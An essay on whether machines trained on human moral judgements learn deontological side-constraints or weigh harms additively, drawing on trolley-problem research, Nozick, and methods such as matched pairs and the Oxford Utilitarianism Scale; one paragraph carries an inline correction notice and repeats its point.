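# Do Machines Trained on Human Moral Judgements Learn Constraints or Add Up Benefits?

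## What separates a side-constraint from a cost that can be outweighed?

A sacrificial dilemma is a case in which harming one person would save several others. Moral philosophers have used two of them, both about a runaway trolley, as standard examples for decades. In the switch case, the trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Both acts kill one person and save five, yet most people accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the man.

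Anyone who holds both of those judgements thinks that something besides the number of deaths matters. People often express this by saying that one may not do certain things to a person, even for a larger benefit to others. One question in machine ethics, the attempt to build systems that make or predict moral judgements, is whether a machine can learn that conviction from human examples.

One way to build such a system is to write principles into it. Another is learning from judged cases, in which people label many examples as right, wrong, better or worse, and engineers train a model to predict the labels without giving it any principle. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The finished model then returns a verdict, or a probability, for cases nobody has labelled. The labels don't include reasons. If the switch case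 is labelled "acceptable" and the footbridge case "wrong", many differences between the two descriptions would explain the labels equally well. In the footbridge case, for example, the man's body stops the trolley, the killer uses his hands, and the word "push" appears.

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* that nobody programs language models with moral rules, and that whatever moral sense they have comes implicitly from their training data and later optimisation. Those data include far more than judged cases, so a language model's answer to a dilemma is weaker evidence about what judged cases teach than the answer of a model trained only on such cases.

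### Consequences, rights and side-constraints

Consequentialism holds that whether an act is right depends only on how good the resulting state of the world is. Utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, measures that goodness by adding up everyone's welfare. Aggregate reasoning means choosing the option with the best total of harms and benefits across everyone affected. It gives the same answer in the switch and footbridge cases, since acting leaves four more people alive in each. By this reasoning, a surgeon is also right to kill one healthy patient and give his organs to five dying ones, provided the killing has no other important effects.

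Deontology is the main rival. On its most familiar versions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), some choices are wrong however good their effects. Deontologists then have to explain why flipping the switch is permissible. One of several competing explanations is that whoever pushes the large man intends the harm as a means, while the bystander at the switch only foresees that a worker will die. Another, based on causation, is that redirecting an existing threat differs morally from creating a new one. A third is that pushing the large man saves the five only by using his body, whereas diverting the trolley would save them even if the side track were empty.

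These explanations agree on the two standard cases but disagree on others. In one variant, the side track loops back to the main line, and only the lone worker's body stops the trolley from coming round and hitting the five. Diverting the trolley now uses him to save them, so a theory that forbids using people forbids the diversion, while a theory that permits redirecting threats still allows it. Even philosophers who believe in constraints therefore don't agree on a single constraint that a model could have learned.

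A right, in the sense used here, is a claim that other people not treat its holder in certain ways. The American philosopher Robert Nozick opened his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by declaring that individuals have such rights. He treated these rights as side-constraints, which limit what a person may do even to prevent more violations of the same rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates this with a killer, W, who is about to murder X, Y and Z. If A can stop W only by killing B, A still may not kill B, because A has a duty not to kill rather than a duty to minimise the number of killings.

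A side-constraint rules out some options before the agent compares the rest, whereas a cost leaves every option available and lowers the score of some. Lecture notes on Nozick from Pomona College illustrate a consequence of this with a sheriff who could save several innocent people by killing one. On Nozick's view, the sheriff may save them if he can do so without violating a constraint, but he faces no dilemma, because he has no duty to save them that conflicts with his duty not to kill.

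Nozick contrasted side-constraints with a "utilitarianism of rights", which counts every violation of a right as bad and tells agents to minimise the total, whoever commits the violations. LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* gives the example of punishing someone known to be innocent to calm a mob that would otherwise violate more people's rights. A utilitarian of rights may care enormously about rights but will still violate one person's rights to protect several other people's. Similarly, a model could give great weight to avoiding killing without having learned a side-constraint against it.

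Nozick's argument for side-constraints starts from the fact that each of us sometimes accepts a pain now for a larger benefit later. He argues that this does not justify making some people bear costs so that others gain more, because there is no larger being that both suffers the sacrifice and enjoys the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Nozick objects that utilitarians need not believe in any such being. They can hold that it is rational to minimise costs wherever they fall, and that one person's prudence is a special case of this. The objection seems right to the extent that the separateness of persons does not by itself yield a prohibition. Nozick also needed the premise that balancing costs against benefits makes sense only within a single life.

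Side-constraints also raise a puzzle that philosophers call the paradox of deontology. If killing is so terrible, why forbid one killing that would prevent five others? One reply is that each agent has a duty not to kill, but no duty to minimise the total number of killings. Critics find this self-regarding, as if the point were to avoid personal guilt. Another reply is that wrongs to separate people do not add up, but this has an implausible consequence. If harms do not add up either, five deaths are no worse than one, and the bystander has no reason to pull the switch.

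### Four rules for killing one to save N

The theories are easier to compare as decision rules. Suppose an agent can save N people by killing one, as in the footbridge case, and every life counts as one unit.

A pure sum permits killing one person to save N others if N − 1 is greater than 0, that is, if it saves at least two people. A sum with an additive penalty also subtracts a fixed amount, λ, for the killing itself, in addition to the death, and permits it if N − 1 is greater than λ. Threshold deontology forbids the killing unless the harm it would prevent exceeds a very high threshold, here T lives. An absolute constraint forbids the killing for every N.

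The additive penalty is not a philosopher's invention for the sake of the comparison. In Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, it is the working part of a model fitted to choices from the Moral Machine, an online game about whom an autonomous car should spare. The model gives each character a utility, adds up the utilities on each side of the road, and then adds a weighted term for each moral principle in play:

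value of a side = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

Here uᵢ is the utility of character i, lᵢ is 1 if that character stands on the side in question and 0 if not, fₘ is 1 if principle m applies and 0 if not, and λₘ is the weight of that principle. One principle is a preference for allowing harm over doing it, which lowers the value of a side that the car must swerve to save. The original notation adds a term that may be negative, while the rule above subtracts a positive λ, but the result is the same.

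With λ set at 50 and T at 52, the four rules give these verdicts on the killing:

| Rule | Permits the killing if | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 50 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sum | N − 1 > 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sum with additive penalty | N − 1 > 50 | no | no | no | yes |
| Threshold deontology | N ≥ 52 | no | no | no | yes |
| Absolute constraint | never | no | no | no | no |

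The ordinary footbridge case is the N = 5 column, where three of the four rules give "no". A model that refuses to push the man to save five people might therefore be applying an absolute constraint, a constraint with a threshold, or a sum that gives killing a large negative weight. Its refusal rules out only the fourth rule.

Raising the number of people saved helps a little in distinguishing an absolute constraint from a large cost. Agrawal and his co-authors ask whether people who refuse to push a man to save five workers would decide the same way, and with the same confidence, if a million were on the track. Willingness to push him to save a million would rule out an absolute constraint. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because an additive penalty equal to two million lives would also produce one. For any finite list of numbers, some penalty is large enough to produce a refusal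 at every number on the list. Rawling, in *Deontology*, describes an absolute constraint as a reason of infinite strength and a threshold constraint as one of finite strength.

An experiment that varies only the number of people saved cannot distinguish the additive penalty from the threshold. At λ = 50, the penalised sum first permits killing at N = 52, because at N = 51 the net benefit of 51 − 1 = 50 does not exceed the penalty. Threshold deontology with T = 52 also first permits killing at N = 52, so the two rows of the table agree at every N, including values the table omits.

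A penalised sum and threshold deontology still differ in how they treat benefits below the crossing point. The penalised sum counts them from the first life onwards, but the penalty outweighs them. In threshold deontology, the constraint determines what to do and benefits carry no weight until the stakes become catastrophic, when consequentialism applies. Nozick left room for such a view in a footnote about avoiding "catastrophic moral horror". *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), a chapter on his moral theory, argues that he moves illicitly from "to some extent" to "entirely". The charge is relevant here because a large λ would produce a right that resists trade-offs only to some extent.

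Nobody has a good account of why threshold deontology should set its threshold at a thousand lives and not nine hundred. Its defenders also disagree about whether one threshold applies to every wrong or whether it rises with the gravity of the act, so that stepping on a snail takes less to justify than stepping on a baby. Zamir and Medina, in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, propose writing such constraints as mathematical threshold functions, which makes the view more precise but doesn't settle where the threshold belongs. The view also gives an odd result just below the threshold. If 51 people are in danger and T is 52, an agent could drag one more person into danger, thereby make the killing permissible, and then save all 52. The penalised sum has the same flaw at the same number.

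### Cases that separate the rules

An experimenter can tell the rules apart only by varying something other than the number of lives. The switch and footbridge cases already do this by holding the outcome fixed and changing the means. A pure sum permits both actions because the net gain is four lives in each case. The other rules can distinguish them if the penalty or constraint applies to a feature of the push that the diversion lacks, such as the use of a person's body. With λ at 50, the push scores 4 − 50 and is forbidden, while the diversion scores 4 and is permitted.

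The effect of a penalty depends on what it applies to. If it applies to any intervention, as the swerving term does in the Moral Machine model, a penalty of 50 forbids the diversion too. A model that rejects both actions has then shown a reluctance to act, but not whether it objects to using people. The standard pair of cases also makes it hard to tell which feature affects a model's answers, because pushing a man differs from throwing a switch in several ways. Fränken et al. address this by changing one feature at a time.

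*Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The text continues from "several respects at once".*

The remedy is to change one feature at a time. Fränken and colleagues write each scenario in eight versions, which differ in whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acts or fails to act.

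Changing the means distinguishes a pure sum from the other rules, but it doesn't distinguish the penalised sum and the two kinds of constraint from one another. Nozick's example of W and his victims draws a further distinction. Suppose five murderers are each about to kill someone, and the agent can stop all five by killing a sixth person. The pure sum permits the killing because one death is better than five. Threshold deontology and the absolute constraint both forbid it, the former because five is far below the threshold of 52.

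Under the penalised sum, the verdict depends on whose killings carry the penalty. If every killing does, whoever commits it, each one subtracts 51 units, 1 for the death and 50 for the killing. Standing by then subtracts 5 × 51 = 255 and intervening subtracts 51, so the rule permits the killing. This is a numerical version of the utilitarianism of rights. If only the agent's own killing carries the penalty, the gain of 4 from fewer deaths is smaller than the penalty of 50, so the rule forbids the killing.

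Comparing murders with accidental deaths sharpens the contrast. Suppose everyone's killings are penalised, so that each counts as much as 51 accidental deaths. Killing one person is then justified only if it saves at least 52 people from a flood, but saving two people from murderers is enough, because two killings are worse than one. If a model's crossing point fell from 52 to two in this way, the model would be minimising violations. If the crossing point stayed at 52, that would fit either a penalty on the agent's own act or a threshold.

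Rawling explains why the case has to be so contrived. A consequentialist can reach most deontological verdicts by counting the forbidden act as itself a bad outcome, a strategy that Rawling and David McNaughton call "the consequentialist vacuum cleaner". The two theories then recommend the same conduct in ordinary life, and differ only where committing one forbidden act would prevent several more of the same kind.

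Trivial benefits provide another test. Suppose killing one innocent person is the only way to spare a million people a headache and, purely for illustration, that a headache is one ten-thousandth as bad as a death. The headaches then add up to 100 deaths. The pure sum permits the killing, and so does the penalised sum, because 100 − 1 exceeds 50. If a headache were less bad, both sums would still permit the killing to spare enough people. An absolute constraint forbids the killing however many people would be spared. Threshold deontology also forbids it if only grave harms count towards the threshold, which is the natural reading of a rule about catastrophes. If headaches count as fractions of a death, it too permits the killing once enough people would be spared.

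A model can answer "no" to the headache case without having a constraint against killing. *Human errors, human values*, a forum essay, describes a dispute over whether torturing one person for fifty years is worse than putting a speck of dust in the eye of each of an astronomically large number of people. Some participants suggested that human values round tiny harms to zero when adding them up. A model that did the same would spare the one person in the headache case but still add up deaths without limit. To test for this, one can ask whether a rescuer, who kills nobody either way, should save one person from death or a million from headaches. If the model chooses the one life there too, it may not be adding up headaches, and its "no" in the headache case is then little evidence of a constraint against killing.

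Even all these cases together may not distinguish threshold deontology from every possible sum. If the penalty applies only to the agent's own acts and varies with their gravity, it can copy a sliding threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology notes that the sliding version can perhaps be shown to match an agency-weighted consequentialism in every verdict. A difference may remain above the threshold, where threshold deontologists have not settled how to reason. Suppose that an agent can kill one person to save 1,000, or kill two to save 1,010. Subtracting the lives lost and a penalty of 50 for each killing gives 949 for the first option and 908 for the second, which favours killing one. A threshold theorist who simply counts lives above the threshold gets 999 and 1,008, and so kills two. One who still gives extra weight to his own killings may also favour killing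 one, in which case only the reasons differ.

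## What do human judgements of such cases look like?

A model trained to predict moral labels can learn a constraint from them only if the people who supplied the labels judged as though they had one. Most people seem to, at least when five lives are at stake. *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene, 2001) reported that most people say yes to the switch and no to the push. Its two experiments each scanned the brains of only nine undergraduates, so they are a poor guide to the size of those majorities.

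Larger samples came from the web. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, put trolley cases to about 5,000 visitors to a website in 2003 and 2004. More than a decade later, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 people through a side branch of the Moral Machine site. The percentages are the shares who accepted the sacrifice:

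| Study | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues | 89% | 56% | 11% |
| Awad and colleagues (average of countries) | 81% | 72% | 51% |

In Hauser's data, 89% of the people asked about the switch case accepted turning the train, and 89% of a different group rejected pushing the man off the footbridge. If the two groups were alike, at least 78% of people would give both of these answers, because only 11% would reject the turn and only 11% would accept the push. No more than 11% would accept both actions, as a pure sum of benefits does.

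Awad's participants ranked the cases in the same order in all 42 countries, but they were far readier to endorse pushing than Hauser's volunteers. This may be partly because Hauser's volunteers said whether the act was morally permissible, while Awad's participants saw two pictures side by side and chose what "the man in blue" should do. The people were different too. Of the roughly 20,000 Awad participants who filled in a survey about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that acceptance of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen for decades, reaching roughly 45 to 60% among people born after 1990. Both samples consist of volunteers, so neither percentage for the footbridge is a safe estimate for humanity, but the order of the cases is much better established.

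The answers in the loop column count against the view that people follow a strict rule against using a person as a means. In that case the lone worker's body stops the trolley, yet a majority in both studies accepted the diversion. Some people may see his death as foreseen but not intended, which would weaken this evidence. Even so, a model that learned "never save people by means of someone's death" from these answers would mispredict the majority's judgement in the loop case.

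### What moves people when the death toll stays the same

In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) tested which of the differences between the push and the switch people object to. They wrote 18 pairs of scenarios, each pair differing in a single feature, and 332 participants rated the harmful act or omission from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory).

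One family of cases involves a runaway boxcar. Frank pushes a man off a footbridge to slow it. Evan pulls a lever that drops the man in front of it. Jeff declines to pull a lever that would keep the man from falling. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man into its new path. In all four versions one man dies and five people live.

The table shows how many points each feature took off the ratings on the seven-point scale. The last column gives the share of justifications in which people named a difference that could explain their own ratings.

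| Feature | Boxcar pair | Drop in that pair | Average drop over six pairs | Adequate justifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting, compared with allowing | Evan and Jeff | 0.70 | 0.89 | 81% |
| Harm as a means, compared with a side effect | Evan and Dennis | 0.50 | 0.46 | 32% |
| Physical contact, compared with none | Frank and Evan | 1.07 | 0.47 | 60% |

Seventeen of the 18 differences were statistically significant, and the remaining one, a contact pair, was in the same direction. The largest average drop came from omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. Responses varied widely, though. In the boxcar pair that tests acting against allowing, the standard deviation of the difference was 2.03 points, nearly three times the mean, so many people must have seen no difference or rated the omission as worse.

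People could usually explain why they had judged an act more harshly than an omission. When their ratings depended on whether harm was a means or a side effect, fewer than a third could explain why, and some denied that there was any moral difference between the two cases they had just rated differently. Reasons collected to improve a set of labels would therefore often leave out the feature that had influenced the judgement.

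Hauser's group compared two scenarios in which throwing a switch harms one person and saves five. The scenarios differ only in whether the harm is what saves the five. When it was, 56% of respondents accepted the act, compared with 72% when the harm was a side effect. This 16-point gap is about a fifth of the 78-point gap between the switch and footbridge cases, so something about pushing the man must matter beyond using him as a means.

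Physical force is a likely factor in these judgements. Touching a victim and pushing him usually go together, but in *Pushing moral buttons*, Greene (2009) separated them and identified a factor he called personal force, present when the agent's own muscles generate the force that acts on the victim. Its effect depended entirely on intention. According to a summary in *The Psychologist*, students judged the agent less harshly for knocking the man off the bridge by accident while trying to reach a switch.

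The simplest kind of penalised sum does not fit this result. It subtracts one fixed amount for using a person and another for muscular force, so force lowers the total by the same amount whether or not the agent is using the victim. To match these judgements, the model needs a further penalty that applies only when the two occur together.

*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries, grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. Participants rated acceptability on a scale from 1 to 9. In the trolley dilemma, personal force lowered ratings by 0.85 points in the East, 1.10 in the South and 0.59 in the West. Using harm as a means also lowered ratings in every cluster.

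The extra penalty for the combination is less certain outside the West. Bago's group used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a hypothesis with the effect than one without it. They treated anything above 10 as strong evidence. The Bayes factor was about 150 billion in the West, 9.4 in the South and 0.6 in the East. But the planned exclusions had removed 80.6% of all participants, many because they already knew such dilemmas. This left 690 people in the South and 323 in the East, though the plan called for 1,800 in each. With nobody excluded, the Eastern trolley data also gave strong evidence for the combined effect. Results from a parallel dilemma set on a speedboat were inconclusive in the East and South with or without the exclusions. Small samples could account for much of the difference between regions, so it would be premature to conclude that the combined penalty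 is specific to the West.

People also care whether the harm would have happened anyway. Fränken and colleagues had 100 people rate everyday scenarios with mild harms, such as a renovation that temporarily closes a well-loved park. Permissibility ratings fell by 0.24 points when the harm was avoidable, compared with 0.09 when it was a means. People did not rate causing harm as less permissible than allowing it, and the estimate leaned slightly the other way. But allowing harm in these scenarios meant failing to stop a colleague, which is rather different from Jeff leaving his lever alone. Omission bias may therefore be strong in life-and-death cases and weak or absent elsewhere, and a model that learned it from trolley problems might apply it too widely.

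### Would enough lives change the verdict?

About half of Awad's participants would push a man to save five, which is inconsistent with an absolute constraint against pushing him. Hauser's and Awad's cases always set one life against five, so they cannot show whether those who refuse would change their answer if more lives were at stake, or how many it would take.

The percentages allow a rough estimate of the penalty, but in units that nobody can convert into lives. In the choice model of Agrawal and colleagues, the difference in value between two options equals ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing the first one. If we treat Awad's averages as such probabilities, the loop diversion scores ln(0.72 / 0.28) = 0.94 and the footbridge push scores ln(0.51 / 0.49) = 0.04. The penalty for going from the loop to the footbridge is therefore 0.90 units. On Hauser's figures, the penalty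 for going from the switch to the footbridge is 4.18.

The number of additional lives needed to make up the 0.90-unit difference depends on how much each life saved adds to the value of pushing. It would take nine if each adds 0.1, and 900 if each adds 0.001. If extra lives add nothing once the act is a push, no number would be enough, which is how an absolute constraint would appear in the model.

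There is some evidence on how people judge a killing when everyone would otherwise die. In one of Greene's dilemmas, participants had to say whether it is appropriate to smother their own crying baby when the noise would otherwise bring enemy soldiers who would kill the baby, the parent and several others. Most said it was, although this is about as direct and personal as a killing can be. They took longer to answer than people typically took to reject pushing the man.

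So these participants allowed at least one exception to the prohibition on killing an innocent person by hand. Their answer doesn't show that they would accept such a killing whenever it saved enough lives, because the baby dies whatever the parent does. Fränken's results suggest that people care a great deal about whether a harm would have happened anyway, even when the harm is mild. Someone could accept smothering the baby and still refuse to push a man who would otherwise have lived, however many people were on the track. The sample was also very small.

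Severe harms can also make it harder to see how other factors affect people's judgements. Fränken's group had found this previously, so they left severe harms out of their main experiment.

### Why people might judge this way

Greene's explanation is that the thought of pushing someone to his death sets off a strong, automatic emotional response, and the thought of hitting a switch does not. He divided his dilemmas into "personal" and "impersonal" ones. A personal dilemma involves serious bodily harm to a particular person or group that does not come from deflecting an existing threat. Brain areas associated with emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas, and some areas associated with working memory were less active. People who judged a personal harm appropriate also answered more slowly than those who judged it inappropriate, as one would expect if they had to override an emotional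 reaction.

Greene, Nystrom and colleagues, in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, developed this into a theory of two processes, one emotional and one closer to abstract reasoning, which sometimes compete. McGuire and colleagues criticised the evidence. Greene (2009), in *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, replied that they had confused the theory with his way of sorting dilemmas, though the two are independent, and that they had ignored or dismissed later behavioural, brain-imaging and patient studies. The logic of the reply seems fair. The sorting was a first attempt, and the later work on personal force shows that it combined several features. The theory can still hold without it, but its proponents then have to identify which features trigger the emotion.

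Fiery Cushman, who led the 2006 study, has proposed dividing the two processes differently. He suggests that one assigns value to types of action based on how those actions have turned out before, while the other works out the likely outcome of a particular act and values that. Shoving people has usually gone badly, so the first process gives the shove a negative value even when it would save five people, but pulling a lever has no such history. This view is appealing because it doesn't need to oppose emotion to reason, since both kinds of value can involve feeling.

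Cushman's division also corresponds to one of the decision rules. If the action's value is fixed and the outcome's value grows with the number saved, adding them gives the sum with an additive penalty. But the division does not by itself require that people add the two. If a sufficiently bad action value could block the act outright, people would behave as though they had a constraint.

John Mikhail, a co-author of Hauser's study, argues that people apply unconscious moral principles to the causes and intentions behind an act, much as speakers follow grammatical rules they cannot state. His main example is the principle of double effect, which may permit harm as a foreseen side effect of a greater good but not as the means to it. Hauser and colleagues found the differences in judgement that this principle predicts, with little variation by gender, age, education or religion in their mostly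 English-speaking sample. Most participants could not give a justification that accounted for their answers. Both findings are what we would expect if people had a moral grammar.

In the same study, 56% accepted harm as a means, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that double effect works like a rule of grammar. If it did, most people should have rejected the act, as they reject an ungrammatical sentence. A defender could reply that other principles sometimes outweigh double effect, but then it works more like a consideration to be weighed than a prohibition.

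Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between acting and omitting, and between means and side effects, also affect people's non-moral representations of events. They give evidence that the distinctions affect moral judgement through these representations. People may, for example, see an agent who acts as more of a cause of the harm than one who fails to act, and blame him more for that reason. If so, the pattern does not require specifically moral rules. I don't think this refutes the grammar view, because the unconscious appraisal of causes and intentions it describes could draw on the same general abilities.

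### Disagreement between people and between countries

People rank the cases in the same order across countries, but differ in how readily they accept sacrifice. Awad's group found that the gap between switch and loop was similar across countries with large samples, but the gap between loop and footbridge varied more. Participants in the United States were among the most willing in the West to sacrifice one person, and those in China and Japan were among the least willing in the East, so comparing only those countries exaggerates the difference between the two regions.

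Acceptance of the sacrifice was higher in countries with higher relational mobility, where people can more easily form new relationships and leave old ones. Across countries, the correlations were 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge, and the association held after controlling for individualism, national income and religiosity. Awad's group suggest a social reason. Other research has found that people place less trust in those who endorse sacrifice, and a bad reputation does more harm where friends are hard to replace. Correlations between countries cannot establish this explanation, but if it is right, some refusals reflect the risk to one's reputation from accepting a sacrifice as well as a view about what the victim is owed.

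Acceptance can mislead in a similar way. Psychologists distinguish two dimensions of utilitarian thinking. Instrumental harm is the willingness to accept harming someone for a greater good, and impartial beneficence is the belief that we should promote everyone's welfare equally. Bago and colleagues found that ratings of the dilemmas correlated at 0.40 to 0.45 with instrumental harm, but only at 0.05 to 0.20 with impartial beneficence. Someone who approves of the push may be less troubled by harming people without being especially committed to everyone's welfare, and we can't tell from a "yes" in a training set which attitude led to it.

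These differences would carry over into training labels. About 89 of every 100 labels on the push would be "wrong" in a dataset built from the answers of Hauser's volunteers, compared with about 49 in one built from Awad's country averages. If an engineer kept only the majority label, a model trained on the first dataset would learn that the push is wrong, while a model trained on the second would learn that it is acceptable, based on a two-point majority. Yet both groups judged the push the worst of the three cases.

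## How is sensitivity to constraints measured in a trained model?

Accuracy on fresh labels doesn't show whether a model has learned a constraint. A model trained on the answers of Hauser's volunteers would score well for rejecting the push, whether it treats pushing as forbidden or as a great harm to be weighed against the benefits. Researchers therefore test the trained model on cases written to distinguish between the two. Most of their methods come from psychology, where experimenters also see people's answers and have to infer what produced them.

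In one way, a model is easier to test than a person. A classifier assigns a probability to each verdict, and a language model assigns one to each possible next word, so an experimenter with access to those probabilities can see how close the model came to answering "yes". An experimenter without access can ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers, which would be impractical with a human volunteer.

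### Matched pairs and rising numbers

Sensitivity to a constraint is measured with matched pairs, which are two cases with the same outcome and one difference, such as whether the victim's death is a means or a side effect. The measure is how much the model's probability of permitting the act differs between the two cases. A model that only added up harms and benefits would give both cases the same probability, so a reliable difference shows that something besides the outcome affects the model's verdicts.

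Crossing several features makes each scenario more informative. Fränken and colleagues, for example, vary three features, so the eight versions of each scenario give four matched pairs for each feature. A crossed design can also reveal features that matter only in combination. Suppose muscular force lowers the probability of permission from 0.60 to 0.55 when the harm is a side effect, and from 0.50 to 0.20 when it is a means. The difference between the two drops, 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, is the extra effect of combining force with harm as a means.

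The two halves of a pair also differ in wording, and models can be sensitive to wording alone. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three fairly small language models three differently framed questions about the same scenario, keeping to one ethical school at a time. They translated the models' answers into logical statements and looked for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the scenario and the school. Some framings introduced slightly different moral tensions, so some contradictions may not be faults, and larger models may be more consistent. But Hauser found a 16-point gap between means and side effect in people, and the same gap in a model would mean little if rephrasing the question also shifted its answers by 16 points. Experimenters have to measure the effect of harmless rewordings first and then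 check whether the moral difference has a larger effect.

Repeating one prompt cannot replace comparing matched variants, because a model could give the same answer to one prompt a hundred times and the opposite answer to a paraphrase. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) treats stability over repetitions as evidence of a reliable tendency and systematic change across matched variants as evidence of sensitivity to moral cues.

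Besides the means, an experimenter can vary the number of people saved. Probabilities allow a finer test here than yes-or-no verdicts do. Suppose each additional life adds 0.1 to the log-odds of permitting a rescue, and killing by pushing carries a penalty of 50 lives:

ln(odds of permitting the switch) = 0.1 × (N − 1)

ln(odds of permitting the push) = 0.1 × (N − 1 − 50)

The probability of permitting the push is then 0.01 at N = 5, 0.48 at N = 50 and 0.99 at N = 100. If a constraint forbade the push at every N, the probability would stay near zero. An experiment that stopped at ten lives could easily miss the difference, because the penalised model's probability is still below 0.02 there. But its log-odds rise by 0.8 between two lives and ten, for both the push and the switch. This equal rise suggests a sum with a penalty. A constraint would make the log-odds rise for the switch but stay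 flat for the push, at least over the range tested, since a threshold might lie beyond it.

A cruder version of the same test removes the stated consequences altogether. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) had models decide 100 dilemmas with and without a statement of what would follow from each option, and they gave the same decision 73% to 97% of the time. This is weak evidence that models are indifferent to consequences, because they can probably guess what will happen from the dilemma itself in most cases. In 64 of the dilemmas, the person described plays a bad role, which may also determine the answer without any weighing.

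### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

Questionnaires use general statements instead of detailed cases. Kahane, Everett and colleagues developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale (*Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, 2017) because they thought trolley cases captured only half of utilitarianism. Respondents rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

Five of the statements measure impartial beneficence:

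- One must give up one's own leg if nothing else would save another person's life in an emergency.
- We should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone with kidney failure.
- People should care equally about everyone on the planet and not favour those close to them.
- Failing to help someone is just as wrong as actively harming them.
- It is wrong to keep money one doesn't need if it could do a great deal of good elsewhere.

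The other four measure instrumental harm:

- It is right to harm an innocent person as a necessary means to helping several others.
- Political oppression should be used, for a short period, if nothing else would secure people's overall well-being.
- Torturing an innocent person is permissible if the information would stop a bomb from killing hundreds.
- Innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall.

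The team had 11 moral philosophers, including utilitarians and opponents of utilitarianism, review 94 candidate statements. They then gave 960 people a revised set of 77 statements and used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike.

In a new sample of 282 people, scores for impartial beneficence and instrumental harm correlated at only 0.14. Fifty people scored above the midpoint on both, 118 on neither, 67 only on impartial beneficence and 47 only on instrumental harm. The two scores were closely related among moral philosophers, but because they rarely are in other people, Kahane, Everett and colleagues, in *The Disunity of Utilitarian Psychology*, advise researchers to report them separately. Separate scores are important for a model because an average total could come from one that would give away its user's savings but never harm anyone, or from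 one with the opposite views.

The instrumental-harm score comes closest to measuring a constraint, but it is still not a good measure of one. A believer in the principle of double effect could accept collateral damage and reject the other three kinds of harm. A threshold deontologist could accept torture to save hundreds while rejecting harm to help "several". Both would get middling average scores, so their answers to individual statements are more informative than the average. Agreeing that failing to help is as bad as harming means rejecting a distinction that many constraints depend on, yet that statement counts towards the impartial-beneficence score.

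The scale omits the most direct statements about constraints. Early versions included the statements that some moral rules should never be broken, however good the consequences, and that some things are wrong because they violate human dignity. Answers to these clustered with answers to statements about sexual morality and deserved punishment, so the team dropped the whole group. They also argued that absolutism is a poor contrast with utilitarianism, because many modern Kantians reject it too. Dropping the statements makes sense for a scale of utilitarian thinking, but a model's low score on instrumental harm shows only that it disagrees with four particular trade-offs. Researchers have to test separately whether it would accept any others.

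In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave the scale to six language models, each working alone and then in discussion with one or two copies of itself. The text reports that discussion raised impartial beneficence overall, but the table of group-versus-solo contrasts gives negative estimates for five of the six models, including −5.36 for Llama 3.3. If the signs in the table are reversed, then discussion lowered acceptance of instrumental harm in most of the models, which would be odd because the paper is about groups becoming more willing to sacrifice people. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, neither the impartial beneficence result nor the instrumental harm result is safe to use.

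### Process dissociation

A refusal to sacrifice someone can come from a strong reluctance to harm or from a weak interest in saving people. Process dissociation, a method from memory research that Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013, estimates the two separately. It requires two versions of each dilemma. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) gives an example from the original set of ten dilemmas. In one version, a driver can avoid hitting a young mother and her child only by swerving into an old lady. In the other, the driver would swerve into a group of children instead of the old lady.

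Psychologists call the old-lady version incongruent, because concern for the outcome favours swerving and reluctance to harm opposes it. The version with the children is congruent, because both count against swerving.

The method treats each answer as the result of two steps. With probability U, concern for the outcome decides. If it does not, reluctance to harm decides with probability D, and the answer is "unacceptable". If neither decides, the answer is "acceptable". This gives two equations:

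P(unacceptable | congruent) = U + (1 − U)D

P(unacceptable | incongruent) = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second from the first leaves U. Dividing the second by (1 − U) leaves D:

U = P(unacceptable | congruent) − P(unacceptable | incongruent)

D = P(unacceptable | incongruent) / (1 − U)

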